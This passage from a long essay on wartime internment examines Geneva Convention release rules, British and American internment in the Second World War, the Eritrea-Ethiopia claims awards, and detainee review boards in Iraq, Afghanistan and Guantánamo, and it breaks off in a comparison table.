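States must then try to return internees to the places where they last lived, or help them get back to their own country, and the state that interned them generally pays for the journey. Internees still waiting to go home when the Convention would otherwise cease to apply remain under its protection until they have resettled.

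The system works best when both sides agree that the fighting is over. On 31 December 2025, 18 prisoners of war from the conflict between Cambodia and Thailand went home. ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric linked their release to commitments in a joint statement, according to the ICRC's *Cambodia-Thailand* (2025). The duty to free them did not depend on the statement, but a clear political end to the fighting makes such a duty much harder to evade.

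### When the war has no clear end

Some wars lapse into ceasefires that break down, or continue at a low level for decades. EJIL: Talk! states that civilian internment must in any case end after the close of military operations, but a state that expects more fighting can say that operations have not closed. The 2025 Commentary considers hostilities closed when there is no reasonable expectation that they will resume. This sensibly means that a one-week truce does not require the release of all internees, but it also lets a government keep people interned through years of little or no fighting if it can point to a real risk of renewed war.

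An open-ended war also makes it easier to justify renewing an internment. The enemy still exists, so the authorities can say in year eight, as in year one, that the electrician might help it.

Suppose an internee was harmless from the start, and each six-monthly review has a 10% chance of finding this out. The chance that he is still interned after two years, or four reviews, is 0.9⁴, about 66%. If the war ends then, Article 133 requires his release anyway. If it continues, there is a 43% chance that he is still interned after four years and a 12% chance after ten. If each review had a 50% chance of finding the mistake, only 6% of such people would remain after two years, and the end of the war would matter much less. The calculation uses invented figures and, like the earlier model, treats each review as independent of the last. But it shows that the outer limit, release at the end of the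 war, mainly protects people whose reviews are poor, and that they lose this protection in an open-ended war.

Under Article 6, much of the Convention stops applying in occupied territory one year after the "general close of military operations". Some articles remain in force for as long as the occupier governs. Article 143 on visits is one of them, but Article 78 and nearly all the rules on treating internees are not. An occupier could therefore claim that it no longer had to review new internees' cases or meet the camp standards for them.

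The argument has two weaknesses. An occupier that is no longer bound by Article 78 also loses the power to intern, as in Sassòli's point about invasions. The ICRC also considers the time limit largely irrelevant in practice, because an army can generally maintain an occupation only through continued military operations, so the one-year period rarely starts to run. On that view, both the protections and the occupier's power to intern last as long as the occupation.

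The only release rule that treats the length of internment as a reason to end it is Article 132, which calls for agreements on people held "for a long time". Those agreements need the enemy's consent, and in the longest wars the two sides may barely be speaking.

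## Internment by nationality or ancestry

A government that interns everyone of one nationality needs no informers, screening officers or hearings, at least at first. Britain came close to doing this in 1940, and in 1942 the United States interned people on its West Coast by ancestry. Both countries also held individual hearings during the war, so their records allow some comparison of the two methods.

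### The British tribunals of 1939

When Britain declared war on 3 September 1939, some 70,000 Germans and Austrians living there became "enemy aliens", citizens of a country at war with Britain. According to *Mapping the German and Austrian population in Great Britain*, a post by EHRI, a European network for Holocaust research, the government knew most of them were refugees from the Nazis and did not want to repeat the mass internment of German men during the First World War.

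The Home Office set up about 120 tribunals to examine every registered German and Austrian over 16. They sent people in category A to internment camps. People in category B stayed free under special restrictions, such as limits on travel, and those in category C were exempt from both. By February 1940 the tribunals had decided about 73,000 cases, according to The National Archives (2015). They had put 569 people in category A, 6,700 in B and about 66,000 in C, so they interned fewer than 1% of the people they examined.

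Each tribunal decided about 600 cases in little more than four months, or six or seven per working day, which left little time to check a refugee's account of his life in Germany. The tribunals' standards also seem to have shifted. According to Hansard (1939), the official record of debates in Parliament, they had decided 13,031 cases by 28 October, interned 186 people and exempted 9,656 from all restrictions, which leaves nearly a quarter in category B. By late November the Home Office had discouraged tribunals from using category B, according to a question in Hansard (1939), and they ended with only about 9% of people in it. The people they saw later were probably not much safer than those they saw first, so the Home Office's instructions may explain much of the change.

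Internees could write to the Home Office, which sent doubtful cases to an advisory committee. According to a minister's answer in Hansard's *Enemy Aliens*, tribunals had made 528 internment orders, and a little over 300 internees' cases were still pending. One member of Parliament complained about an appeal that had waited three and a half months. Another worried that the tribunals had been too lenient, because the enemy seemed to know so much about what was going on in Britain.

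### The mass internment of 1940

Germany invaded the Netherlands and Belgium on 10 May 1940, and stories spread that German residents there had helped the invaders. The next day Sir John Anderson, the home secretary, ordered the internment of all German and Austrian men in a zone along the east and south-east coasts. He told Parliament this was "a measure of military precaution", according to Hansard (1940). He also let chief constables arrest anyone in category C whose reliability they doubted. Asked on 20 June whether the police were interning many refugees without giving a reason, he said this was "perfectly true".

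Anderson told Parliament that if the military asked for action he would take it "unless there are overwhelming arguments to the contrary". This reversed the approach of the tribunals, which had looked for a reason to intern each person. Refugees now needed an overwhelming reason to stay free and had nobody to present it to. Anderson called a general review "out of the question" for the time being.

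After Italy declared war on 10 June, the government ordered the internment of about 4,000 Italians. They included known members of the Fascist Party, and others aged 16 to 70 who had lived in Britain for less than 20 years. By October the government had also interned about 22,200 Germans and Austrians. Anderson's successor, Herbert Morrison, gave a breakdown in Hansard (1940): 1,700 from category A, 5,000 from B, 13,200 from C and 2,300 whom no tribunal had classified. He did not explain why category A had grown from 569. Tribunals had exempted those in category C, almost three in five of the German and Austrian internees, from every special restriction. When a member asked how many were dangerous, Morrison replied that the question was a matter of opinion and degree and "cannot be answered statistically".

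The government had reasons to be afraid. France was collapsing, a German landing seemed likely, and the tribunals had done their work quickly during a quiet phase of the war. A man near a port could do more damage in June 1940 than in December 1939. These points support the coastal order much better than they support the later arrests elsewhere in the country. Anderson offered no new evidence about the men themselves in his June answer.

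#### The Arandora Star and the releases

The camps soon ran out of space. Canada and Australia agreed to take internees, and in June and July 1940 Britain shipped more than 7,500 of them overseas on five vessels. On 2 July a German submarine torpedoed one of these ships, the Arandora Star, about 75 miles west of Ireland. It was carrying 712 Italians, 438 Germans and 374 crew and soldiers, and more than half of those on board died. The Germans included Nazi sympathisers and Jewish refugees.

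The National Archives credits the sinking with turning public sympathy towards the internees. In August the government authorised the release of 1,687 people from categories B and C, and by December it had freed 8,000, with about 19,000 still in camps in Britain, Canada and Australia. Releases passed 12,500 by March 1941 and 17,500 by August, and fewer than 5,000 people were still interned by 1942.

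The government also decided releases largely by category. A White Paper listed the kinds of people who could apply, such as those with useful skills or in poor health. Of the men freed by December, 1,273 had applied to join the Pioneer Corps, an army labour unit. A healthy refugee with no special skill could have to wait longer than a scientist, even if both were equally harmless. So although the government took a few weeks to intern people whom tribunals had cleared, it took more than a year to release most of them.

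### The United States

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the FBI arrested Japanese, German and Italian citizens it had already listed as suspicious, under a 1798 law that lets the president detain enemy nationals. The Justice Department then set up local hearing boards, usually of three civilians. A board questioned each detainee and recommended release, parole or internment, and the attorney general decided. Detainees could not have a lawyer and often did not learn what the evidence was, so the procedure fell well short of a fair review, but it did distinguish between individuals. Of about 695,000 Italian immigrants, the government took 1,881 into custody, or about 0.3%.

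On 19 February 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let military commanders exclude anyone they chose from areas they designated. The order named no group, but Lieutenant General John DeWitt, the army commander on the West Coast, used it to remove everyone of Japanese ancestry from the region. The army and a new civilian agency, the War Relocation Authority, held about 120,000 people in inland camps. About two-thirds were American citizens, many of them children. Even if the Fourth Convention had existed then, it would not have covered those citizens.

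#### The security case

DeWitt argued that Japan might raid the coast, and that many Japanese Americans lived near ports, airfields and power lines. He believed ties of race and culture would lead an unknown number of them to help the enemy. He reported unexplained signal lights and illegal radio transmissions. He called the absence of sabotage so far a "disturbing and confirming indication" that it would come, an argument that left the residents no way to show they were harmless.

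Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer who had studied the community in southern California, disagreed. In January 1942 he estimated that fewer than 3% of its members might act as saboteurs or agents, and he thought the authorities already knew who the most dangerous were. He recommended dealing with each person individually, regardless of citizenship. Nobody could test his estimate, but he knew the community much better than DeWitt did.

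Hawaii is a better test of whether mass internment was necessary. More than a third of its people were of Japanese ancestry, and Japan had attacked it, yet the authorities interned fewer than 2,000 of them and no wave of sabotage followed. The comparison with the mainland is imperfect because Hawaii was under martial law, which restricted everyone. Its economy also depended on Japanese American workers, so commanders had a strong reason not to remove them.

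#### Korematsu and Endo

A court convicted Fred Korematsu, a welder born in California, of staying in the San Francisco area after the army ordered him out. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three on 18 December 1944. Justice Hugo Black wrote that courts must give restrictions on a single racial group "the most rigid scrutiny". The majority nevertheless accepted the army's judgment that some Japanese Americans were disloyal and that it could not quickly find out which. Black cited about 5,000 citizens who had since refused to swear unqualified allegiance to the United States. Most of them had by then spent months in camps, so their refusals are weak evidence of what they would have done in early 1942.

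Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, attacked the claim that there had been no time for hearings. Nearly four months passed between Pearl Harbor and the first exclusion order, and nearly eight before the last. In a footnote he pointed out that British tribunals had examined about 74,000 Germans and Austrians in six months. He did not mention that Britain later interned many of them, but his argument about speed still holds. At the British pace, the same number of boards could have heard the 112,000 people he counted in about nine months, or much less without the children.

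On the same day the Court ruled unanimously for Mitsuye Endo, a former California state employee whose loyalty the government did not dispute. The judges held that the War Relocation Authority had no legal power to detain a citizen it admitted was loyal, and they avoided the constitutional question. The War Department had announced the end of the mass exclusion a day earlier.

The two judgments fit together awkwardly. Under them, the army could remove a loyal citizen from her home because it had not checked her loyalty, but the government could not keep her in a camp after confirming that she was loyal.

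#### The commission and later repudiation

In 1980 Congress created the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, which heard more than 750 witnesses. It concluded in 1983 that military necessity had not justified Executive Order 9066 and that the main causes were "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership". It found no documented act of espionage or sabotage by a Japanese American or a resident Japanese national on the West Coast.

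Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher for the commission who had been held in the camps herself, found an early version of DeWitt's official report on the removal. In it DeWitt wrote that nobody could reliably tell the loyal from the disloyal, however much time they had. War Department officials had the passage changed before publication to blame a lack of time. The Supreme Court therefore upheld the exclusion partly on the ground that time was short, a reason that DeWitt, who ordered it, had not originally given.

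Some people still defended the removal, including John McCloy, who had been a senior War Department official at the time. Defenders have relied on decoded Japanese diplomatic messages from 1941 that discussed recruiting agents among Japanese Americans. The commission replied that the messages did not change its conclusion. The messages show that Japan hoped to recruit some people, which was a good reason to investigate suspects but a very poor reason to remove whole families.

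In November 1983 federal judge Marilyn Hall Patel threw out Korematsu's conviction because the government had withheld evidence that contradicted DeWitt. In 1988 Congress apologised and granted $20,000 to each surviving detainee. The Supreme Court returned to its *Korematsu* judgment in 2018 in *Trump v. Hawaii*, a case about travel restrictions on citizens of several countries, most of them mainly Muslim. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that *Korematsu* had been "gravely wrong the day it was decided". Lawyers disagree about whether his statement formally overruled the earlier judgment, since the outcome of the 2018 case did not depend on that statement. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the majority was again deferring too readily to a claim of national security.

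### Article 44 and refugees from an enemy state

Article 44 of the Fourth Convention covers people like the refugees whom Britain interned in 1940. When a state applies measures of control to foreigners in its territory, the article forbids it to treat refugees whom no government in fact protects as enemy aliens "exclusively on the basis of their nationality."

A Jewish dentist who fled from Vienna to London in 1938 would probably have been a German citizen in law, because Germany had annexed Austria that year, but no German consul would have helped him. Under Article 44, his citizenship alone would not make him an enemy alien. The test is whether a government actually protects him, which an official can usually settle with a few questions about why he left and what would happen if he went home.

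The word "exclusively" limits the protection Article 44 gives refugees. A state may still consider a refugee's nationality alongside other evidence, and may intern him if he is dangerous. The article also does not stop the police from investigating anyone, which partly addresses the fear, common in 1940, that Germany had hidden spies among the refugees.

Internment must meet the test of absolute necessity in Article 42, and the Čelebići judges held that enemy nationality alone does not satisfy it. A government might argue that Article 44 nevertheless implies a power to intern enemy nationals who are not refugees as a group, because the article would be pointless if nationality alone could never justify internment. But the article applies to every measure of control, including milder ones such as registration or reporting to the police, which a state may impose on enemy nationals in general.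 It would therefore still protect refugees from being subjected to those measures solely because of their nationality, even if nobody could be interned on that ground.

### Eritrea and Ethiopia

A war between Eritrea and Ethiopia from 1998 to 2000 led to two rulings on how states may treat enemy nationals. The peace agreement of December 2000 created a commission of five arbitrators, which in December 2004 decided both countries' claims about civilians. The commission applied the Convention mostly as customary law, because Eritrea had joined only in August 2000, and required clear and convincing evidence of each violation.

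When Ethiopian troops advanced deep into Eritrea in May 2000, Eritrea responded by detaining several thousand of the 80,000 to 90,000 Ethiopians still living there. In its *Partial Award Civilians Claims Ethiopia's Claim 5* (2004), the Eritrea Ethiopia Claims Commission found no sign of any process for identifying who was a threat or for reviewing detentions. Many detainees were day labourers. A person's chance of detention seemed to depend heavily on where he lived, since Eritrea detained many people in the port of Massawa and fewer in the capital, Asmara.

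Eritrea argued that some of the Ethiopians had endangered security by celebrating their army's victories, and that others had asked for protection from angry crowds. The arbitrators doubted that many people had requested internment. They held that Eritrea had the burden of showing a substantial basis for suddenly seizing thousands of people, and that it had not shown the detentions to be "absolutely necessary". Untrained guards beat detainees in several camps and shot dead at least 15 people at one of them, Wi'a, on 11 July 2000.

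The other ruling comes closer to a direct comparison, because Ethiopia had screened some people and not others. More than 66,000 people in Ethiopia had registered for Eritrea's 1993 independence referendum, and the arbitrators held that those who qualified to take part had become citizens of both countries. When war came, local security committees looked for people who had raised money for Eritrea or been active in organisations that supported its government. By its own count, Ethiopia identified and expelled 15,475 people, and it stripped them of their Ethiopian nationality. The Eritrea Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Partial Award Civilians Claims Eritrea's Claims 15, 16, 23 & 27–32* (2004) records that the process was hurried, with no written notice and few appeals. The arbitrators still accepted it, because Ethiopia had applied "reasonable criteria" to individuals in wartime.

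The arbitrators reached the opposite result for dual nationals who stayed in Ethiopia and lost their Ethiopian nationality without any screening. The two sides' estimates of their number ranged from 24,000 to 50,000. There was no evidence that these people were a threat and apparently no way to appeal, so the arbitrators found the measure arbitrary. They also condemned Ethiopia for letting local authorities near the border round up dual nationals and force them into Eritrea. These findings concern nationality and expulsion, and the legal test for internment is stricter. Still, the bar for taking away citizenship was rather low if even a hasty screening could make it lawful.

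The law on expulsion leaves considerable room for group decisions. The Eritrea Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that a state at war has broad powers to expel enemy nationals, and it quoted a legal treatise under which the state could expel all of them. It therefore held that Eritrea had the right to expel Ethiopians directly from its camps, although Eritrea had interned them unlawfully. One possible explanation is that a person sent home regains his freedom, though this matters less to someone who has lived his whole life in the country that expels him.

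Ethiopia had interned about 85 Eritrean university students of military age, some with military training. The arbitrators upheld this, reasoning that the students might have gone home and joined the Eritrean army. They relied on Article 35, which lets a state stop foreigners from leaving if their departure would harm its national interests. This is hard to reconcile with the Čelebići judges' view that military age is not necessarily a ground for internment, and a state can sometimes stop people from leaving without interning them. The arbitrators could not tell whether the students had been able to appeal, so they found no violation on that point.

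Ethiopia had also held Eritrean farmers as prisoners of war, sometimes for years. They included boys in their early teens and men well past military age. The arbitrators found these detentions unlawful. By classifying the farmers as soldiers, Ethiopia had avoided having to justify holding each of them.

### An illustration: 100,000 people and 500 threats

In this invented example, a country at war has 100,000 enemy nationals, of whom 500 are dangerous. A hearing board examines all of them. It interns 80% of the dangerous people and wrongly interns 2% of the other 99,500.

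The board interns 400 dangerous people and 1,990 harmless ones, and misses 100 dangerous people. It is right about 98% of the harmless people it sees, but they outnumber the dangerous people so heavily that only about one internee in six is dangerous.

If the government interns everyone instead, it catches the 100 dangerous people the board missed, but it also interns 97,510 more harmless people, about 975 for each additional dangerous person. The result depends mainly on the base rate, the share of the group that is dangerous. In the table, only that share changes and the board stays the same.

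| Share who are dangerous | Dangerous people the board misses | Extra harmless people interned if everyone is held | Extra harmless people per extra dangerous person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 97,510 | 975 |
| 3% | 600 | 95,060 | 158 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 88,200 | 44 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 49,000 | 5 |
| 90% | 18,000 | 9,800 | About 0.5 |

Ringle estimated that at most 3% of Japanese Americans were dangerous. At that rate, interning everyone would mean interning about 158 more harmless people for each additional dangerous one. If a government were willing to intern up to ten harmless people to catch one more dangerous person, interning everyone would meet its standard only if at least about 33% were dangerous.

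The example treats all dangerous people as equally dangerous, though one of the 100 the board missed might be able to blow up a munitions depot. It also gives the government only two choices, internment or complete freedom. Britain's category B was a third choice, and restricting doubtful people without interning them would reduce the harm both when the board misjudged a harmless person and when it missed a dangerous one. A real government also does not know what share of people are dangerous or how accurate its boards are. Morrison could not say how many of his 22,200 internees were dangerous, even after interning them.

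### When a group rule could still be defended

One possible defence is that there is no time to hold hearings. If an enemy may land within days, a government could detain everyone in a small area near the beaches and sort them afterwards. The British coastal order of May 1940 comes closest to this case, since it covered only men in one zone when alarm was greatest. The defence weakens with every week, and it cannot justify postponing hearings until "circumstances permit", as Anderson did. It was also weaker for Britain than for most governments, because the tribunals had already held the hearings.

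A group rule is also easier to defend if a very large share of the group is dangerous. Prisoners of war are the usual example, because a soldier's job is to fight. Nationality and ancestry are far weaker signs of danger, particularly among people who fled the enemy government. Membership of an armed group falls in between, and Israel has experimented with legal presumptions based on it.

A lack of usable evidence about individuals, the defence that DeWitt's original report relied on, supports a group rule only if the government also has good reason to think that the share of dangerous people is high, or that a single missed one could cause a disaster. If a board can only guess, its hearings add nothing, and the government must choose between interning everyone and interning no one. With 500 threats among 100,000 people, interning everyone means holding 199 harmless people for each dangerous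 one. On the West Coast, Ringle's work and the arrests of December 1941 suggest that the authorities already had usable evidence. Britain had even more, because the tribunals had filled in a card for each person they saw, usually with the reason for their decision on the back.

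## Review boards in Iraq, Afghanistan and Guantánamo

The largest modern systems of individual review developed in wars where the Fourth Convention did not require them. Most recent wars have been between a state and an armed group. Vogel (2019) confirms in *Beyond Geneva* that in such wars neither common Article 3 nor Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty on non-international conflicts, requires anyone to check a detainee's status or the continuing need to hold him. Armed forces therefore borrowed rules from the Fourth Convention, either as policy or under a UN mandate. Vogel, a former Pentagon official who drafted some of the resulting rules, estimates that since September 2001 the United States has detained well over 100,000 people in Iraq and Afghanistan and at its naval base in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba.

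### Borrowing the Convention's rules

Suppose the occupation of the electrician's country ends, and a new government asks the foreign army to stay and help it fight an armed group. He is still in the same hut with the same guards, but he has lost his right of appeal under Article 78 because the war is no longer between states. Whether anyone reviews his case now depends on local law, human rights law and the army's own orders.

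*International Law and the Procedural Regulation of Internment in Non-International Armed Conflict* (Hill-Cawthorne, 2014) argues that the law sets few rules in this area but generally prohibits internment that the conflict does not make necessary. The paper also concludes that human rights treaties continue to govern detention unless a state formally suspends them. The United States maintained that human rights law did not apply to its detentions in Iraq, so those treaties gave people in its camps little help.

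International forces had already improvised rules in smaller operations, two of which are described by Ashley Deeks, a US State Department lawyer on leave when she wrote *Administrative Detention in Armed Conflict*. In Kosovo, the NATO commander could order detention for 30 days and renew it without limit, after consulting a panel whose advice he could reject. In East Timor in 1999, the Australian commander had to give security detainees written reasons within 144 hours and allow them up to seven days to answer. But he also made the decision on their detention, and there was no separate appeal.

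Deeks recommends that states adopt the Fourth Convention's core procedures as policy in every kind of war, along with a duty to tell detainees why they are being held. She calls these procedures "battle-tested". One advantage of her proposal is that an army need not first settle what kind of war it is fighting. But a government can change its own policy, and a detainee usually cannot enforce it.

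### The UN mandate in Iraq

The occupation of Iraq ended on 28 June 2004, when the Coalition Provisional Authority, the occupiers' administration, handed power to an interim Iraqi government. The coalition aimed to keep the right to "detain, intern, and interrogate" after the handover, according to a December 2003 briefing by the Department of Defense (2003).

Security Council resolution 1546, adopted on 8 June 2004, gave the coalition that power by authorising the multinational force to take "all necessary measures" for security, in line with letters annexed to the resolution. One letter, from US Secretary of State Colin Powell, listed internment "where this is necessary for imperative reasons of security". Deeks explains that the wording came from Article 78, to signal that the ground for detention would stay the same. Later resolutions extended the mandate to the end of 2008.

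The resolution had no review procedure. Memorandum 3, which the Coalition Provisional Authority revised the day before it dissolved, supplied one. Anyone the coalition held for more than 72 hours was entitled to a review within seven days of detention and another within six months. After 18 months the coalition had to release an internee or hand him to the Iraqi courts, unless a committee of senior American, British and Iraqi officials approved a longer stay. Anyone interned as a child had to be released within a year. The Fourth Convention has no such time limits, so on paper these internees had some protections that the electrician lacked during the occupation.

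#### Al-Jedda v United Kingdom

The case of Hilal Al-Jedda, a dual Iraqi and British citizen, tested whether the mandate was enough to justify internment. American soldiers arrested him in Baghdad in October 2004. British forces then held him in Basra for more than three years on suspicion of helping to bring an explosives expert into Iraq for attacks on coalition troops, but never charged him. As a British citizen, he would not have been a protected person in British hands even during the occupation.

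Britain had not suspended the right to liberty under the European Convention on Human Rights, but it argued that resolution 1546 obliged it to intern dangerous people and that this obligation overrode other treaties under the UN Charter. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted the argument in 2007. In July 2011 the European Court of Human Rights rejected it by 16 votes to one. The judges presumed that the Security Council does not intend to make states breach human rights unless it says so clearly. They read the resolution as permitting internment but not requiring it, and noted that even under the Fourth Convention internment is a last resort and is never required.

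Three years after that judgment, the *Hassan* ruling allowed European armies to intern people without formally suspending rights, but only in wars between states. In January 2017 Britain's Supreme Court held that the law of war does not itself provide a power to detain in non-international conflicts, but that the Security Council's resolutions on Iraq and Afghanistan did. It also found that British forces in Afghanistan had given a detainee no effective way to challenge his detention. A UN mandate may therefore provide the legal ground for internment, but the state must still provide a fair review.

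### Reviewing files in Iraq

Brian Bill, a US Navy lawyer who worked on detention in Iraq in 2007 and 2008, gives the fullest account of the American reviews in *Detention Operations in Iraq* (2010). He reports that the coalition held more than 26,000 people at the peak in late 2007. A unit that captured someone normally had 14 days to release him or ask for longer internment, which a brigade commander had to approve. The unit then sent the detainee to Camp Cropper, near Baghdad airport, with a form and at least two sworn statements.

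Military lawyers checked whether this evidence showed an imperative threat to security. They had seven days, counted from the detainee's arrival at the camp, so a lawyer might first see the case three weeks after capture. Bill concedes that the memorandum's seven-day review might instead refer to the brigade commander's decision. In autumn 2007 more than 60 detainees arrived each day, and ten to twelve lawyers worked in shifts around the clock. They never met the detainees. If the evidence was too weak, they invited the capturing unit to send more before they released anyone.

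Many cases rested on informants whom nobody was likely to interview again. Bill recalls a man whose neighbour had accused him of insurgent activity. The man said the two were feuding because he had accused the neighbour's daughter of immoral behaviour. The same neighbour had reported another detainee, whose case came up at the same time, after that detainee complained that the neighbour ran a brothel. The board voted to release both men. It might have missed the pattern if the cases had come up months apart.

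#### The Combined Review and Release Board

From August 2004 the Combined Review and Release Board heard appeals and carried out the six-monthly reviews. It began with six members from Iraqi ministries and three coalition officers, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Iraq Detainee Board Reviews 300 Cases During First Week* (2004). Detainees did not attend. By 2007 the board had a hundred or more files to consider each day. Bill describes a standard working day of twelve hours, which would leave about seven minutes per file.

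Bill's main criticism is that a detainee's file hardly changed from one review to the next. Only the board members differed, so evidence that had satisfied one board would usually satisfy the next. He says the board recommended release in 12 to 15% of cases.

Military figures from the board's early years are much higher. By June 2005 it had approved more than 2,700 people for outright release and another 5,300 for release to guarantors, and had refused 6,500, a release rate of about 55%, according to JURIST's *Over half of all Iraqi detainees being released after case reviews* (2005). The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Military Releases 390 Iraqi Detainees* gives more than 15,300 recommendations for release from 29,500 cases by February 2006, or 52%. Together the two counts imply that the board favoured release in nearly half the cases it heard between those dates.

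The figures may differ because the rate fell after the board had cleared the weakest cases from its first backlog and began to see the same people again. The military may also have counted cases differently at different times. Bill's percentages are rough averages, and he reports that the data behind them are lost.

### Hearing the detainee in person

By 2007 riots were becoming common at Camp Bucca, the largest camp. Detainees saw other men leave but did not know why, and some were angry that nobody had told them how the decisions were made. Major General Douglas Stone, who ran detention in Iraq, set up a new system of boards, the Multi-National Force Review Committee, which met inside the camps and heard each detainee.

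Three American officers or senior enlisted soldiers read the file the night before. At the hearing they explained the test, described the unclassified evidence, listened to the detainee's answer and questioned him through an interpreter. Stone instructed them in writing to judge the threat he posed that day and to treat his conduct before capture as only one indication. They also saw a report on his behaviour in the camp and any classes he had taken. Nine boards, each hearing 20 cases a day, six days a week, could in theory complete 1,080 reviews a week, enough to see 26,000 people every six months.

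The first boards recommended release in just under 25% of cases, partly because the coalition wanted to free people for Ramadan and had sent the boards low-risk detainees. But the rate stayed at about 25% when the boards moved on to ordinary cases, and it later rose above 40%.

Combat units complained that the committee existed only to release people. In early 2008 the command gave them two of the three seats on each panel, with new members every week. On the first Saturday the release rate fell to around 20%, but it rose each day and by Thursday was again near 40%. Within several months, new members were recommending release at about that rate from their first day. These soldiers had more reason than anyone to fear a mistaken release, so their change of mind is good evidence that they learned something about the detainees from the hearings. They may also have picked up the habits of the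 permanent staff.

#### Who had the last word

The boards only made recommendations. The military sent each proposed release to the unit that had captured the detainee. If the unit objected, it had to supply more information, and a second board heard the case. Stone or his successor then decided. The ICRC objected that board members worked for the general whose decisions they were reviewing, and that a review should be final. Bill replies that the general never interfered in individual cases and followed the great majority of recommendations.

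One of Bill's anecdotes shows how easily rank can influence a vote. General David Petraeus, who commanded the whole force, watched a hearing about a man whom soldiers had found in a house at the end of a bomb's trigger wire. All three members provisionally voted to keep him. As Petraeus left, he remarked that he would have voted for release, and the two officers then changed their votes, while the enlisted member did not.

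Bill says that Iraq's central criminal court convicted just under 60% of the detainees the coalition brought before it. An acquitted detainee remained interned, and a review board could keep him in the camp on secret evidence the court had not seen.

An agreement between the United States and Iraq ended this system in January 2009. American forces then had to hand over for prosecution any detainees the Iraqis could charge, and release the rest. *Iraq and the Military Detention Debate* (Chesney, 2011) uses Iraq to dispute the common assumption that a state with a lawful basis for detention without charge can continue it for years. A host government that recovers its authority will want its own courts to decide who stays in prison.

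### Afghanistan from 2009

The United States had held people at Bagram air base since early in the Afghan war. Under the old rules, a detainee could make a statement at his first review, but the board members could not question him, and he could not attend later reviews. In August 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander, warned that detention could become a "strategic liability" because Afghans saw it as secretive and unfair.

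The Detainee Review Boards that began that year held a first hearing within about 60 days of a detainee's arrival and another every six months. Three officers decided whether the detainee had belonged to or substantially supported the Taliban, al-Qaeda or associated forces, and whether he was still a threat. Each detainee had a "personal representative", a soldier who helped him present his case.

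Observers disagreed about how well this worked. *Detained and Denied in Afghanistan* (Eviatar, 2011), a report for the advocacy group Human Rights First, draws on seven hearings and interviews with 18 former detainees. Fifteen representatives served about 1,700 detainees, more than 100 each, after a 35-hour course. Nobody called a witness at the hearings observed. When soldiers reported explosive residue on a detainee, his representative did not ask whether they had found it before or after showing him the explosives. *New Detention Rules Show Promise and Problems*, from the Open Society Foundations, whose observer had a better impression, describes representatives who challenged the evidence and village elders who assured the board that a detainee would find work. Both accounts may be accurate, since each observer saw only a few hearings.

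Both groups objected to secret evidence. In the Los Angeles Times' *Review board weighs in on Afghan detainees* (2011), Colonel Peter Masciola, who oversaw the hearings, defended the secrecy by saying that the enemy could use the information. He said the boards' task was to find out whether a detainee would return to the fight if released.

#### Recommendations without release

The boards could not order a release. Eviatar believed that more than a dozen of the roughly 41 non-Afghans at Bagram were still there after boards had recommended their release or transfer, along with an unknown number of Afghans. She calls this a classic case of arbitrary detention. Detainees also had little hope of help from American courts. Human Rights Watch's *Bagram Detainee Review Boards Better, Still Falling Short* (2010) reports that in May 2010 a federal appeals panel ruled that people captured elsewhere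 and taken to Bagram had no right to judicial review.

Eviatar claimed that international law entitles every detainee in the Afghan conflict to an impartial review by a body that makes the final decision. Chesney, the law professor who also wrote on Iraq, called this "a rather bold claim" in *Eviatar on the DRB process in Afghanistan* (2011). His doubt is justified for the law of war, which contains no such rule for non-international conflicts. Her argument rests on human rights law, so it depends on whether that law binds a state fighting abroad.

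Outcomes are harder to judge than procedures. The number of detainees rose from about 600 in 2008 to 1,700 in 2011, but soldiers made more than 1,300 arrests in 2010, up from about 500 in 2009. The growth is therefore weak evidence of how often boards recommended release. The United States later handed the prison to the Afghan government, which in February 2014 freed 65 men whom American commanders considered dangerous, although both governments had read much the same evidence.

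### Guantánamo's two questions

At Guantánamo the United States combined the prisoner-of-war model with the civilian one. It claimed the power to hold men who had belonged to or supported al-Qaeda, the Taliban or associated forces, for as long as the fighting lasted. Like prisoners of war, they were held for their status, but they had no immunity from prosecution and the war had no likely end. In 2004 and 2005 military tribunals reviewed the status of 558 men and confirmed it for 520. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that this process was an inadequate substitute for a court, and that detainees could challenge their detention before federal judges.

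Those judges decide whether a man was part of the enemy force, not whether he is still dangerous, so a former Taliban cook could lose in court even if he no longer threatened anybody. President Barack Obama's executive order of March 2011 created the Periodic Review Boards to consider that second question. Senior officials from six government bodies decide whether holding a man is still necessary "to protect against a significant threat to the security of the United States". Vogel, who drafted the order, calls the courts' step "status review" and the boards' step "threat review".

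He lists factors that a threat review may consider, including whether the detainee has cut ties with the group, what he plans to do after release, whether relatives will vouch for him and whether the receiving country can keep him peaceful. The last factor concerns a foreign government's police more than the detainee himself, so two equally harmless men can get different decisions because of where they were born.

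#### Intervals and results

Detainees get a full hearing every three years and a file review every six months. emptywheel's *What about Indefinite Detention in Afghanistan* (2011) points out that hearings were much more frequent at Bagram, where they were held every six months. Detainees get an unclassified summary of the case and a personal representative, and may also bring a private lawyer. Eviatar's HuffPost article *New Obama Admin Procedures Import Troubling Aspects of Afghanistan Detention Review* argues that the order repeated the faults of the Afghan boards because it relied on secret evidence and did not guarantee a lawyer.

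The order promised every eligible man a first hearing within a year, but the boards held none until November 2013. Officials had earlier described 41 of the 64 eligible men as "too dangerous to release". By June 2016 the boards had decided 35 cases and recommended releasing 24 men, or 69% (Worthington, 2016, *Two More Prisoners, a Moroccan and an Afghan, Seek Release from Guantánamo*). When Obama left office in January 2017, they had cleared 38 of the 64.

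Clearance did not give a man the right to leave. The government still had to find a country willing to take him, agree security conditions and meet the restrictions Congress had placed on transfers. The Moroccan in Worthington's title, Abdul Latif Nasir, was cleared in July 2016 and went home in July 2021. A Tunisian whom an earlier review had cleared by 2010 left only in December 2024. During Donald Trump's first term, from 2017 to 2021, one man left Guantánamo, under a plea agreement. By January 2025 the prison held 15 men.

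### What raised release rates

The four systems differed in several ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one feature.

| | Iraq, file board | Iraq, hearing board | Afghanistan | Guantánamo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine interval | Six months | Six months | Six months | Three years, with a file check every six months |
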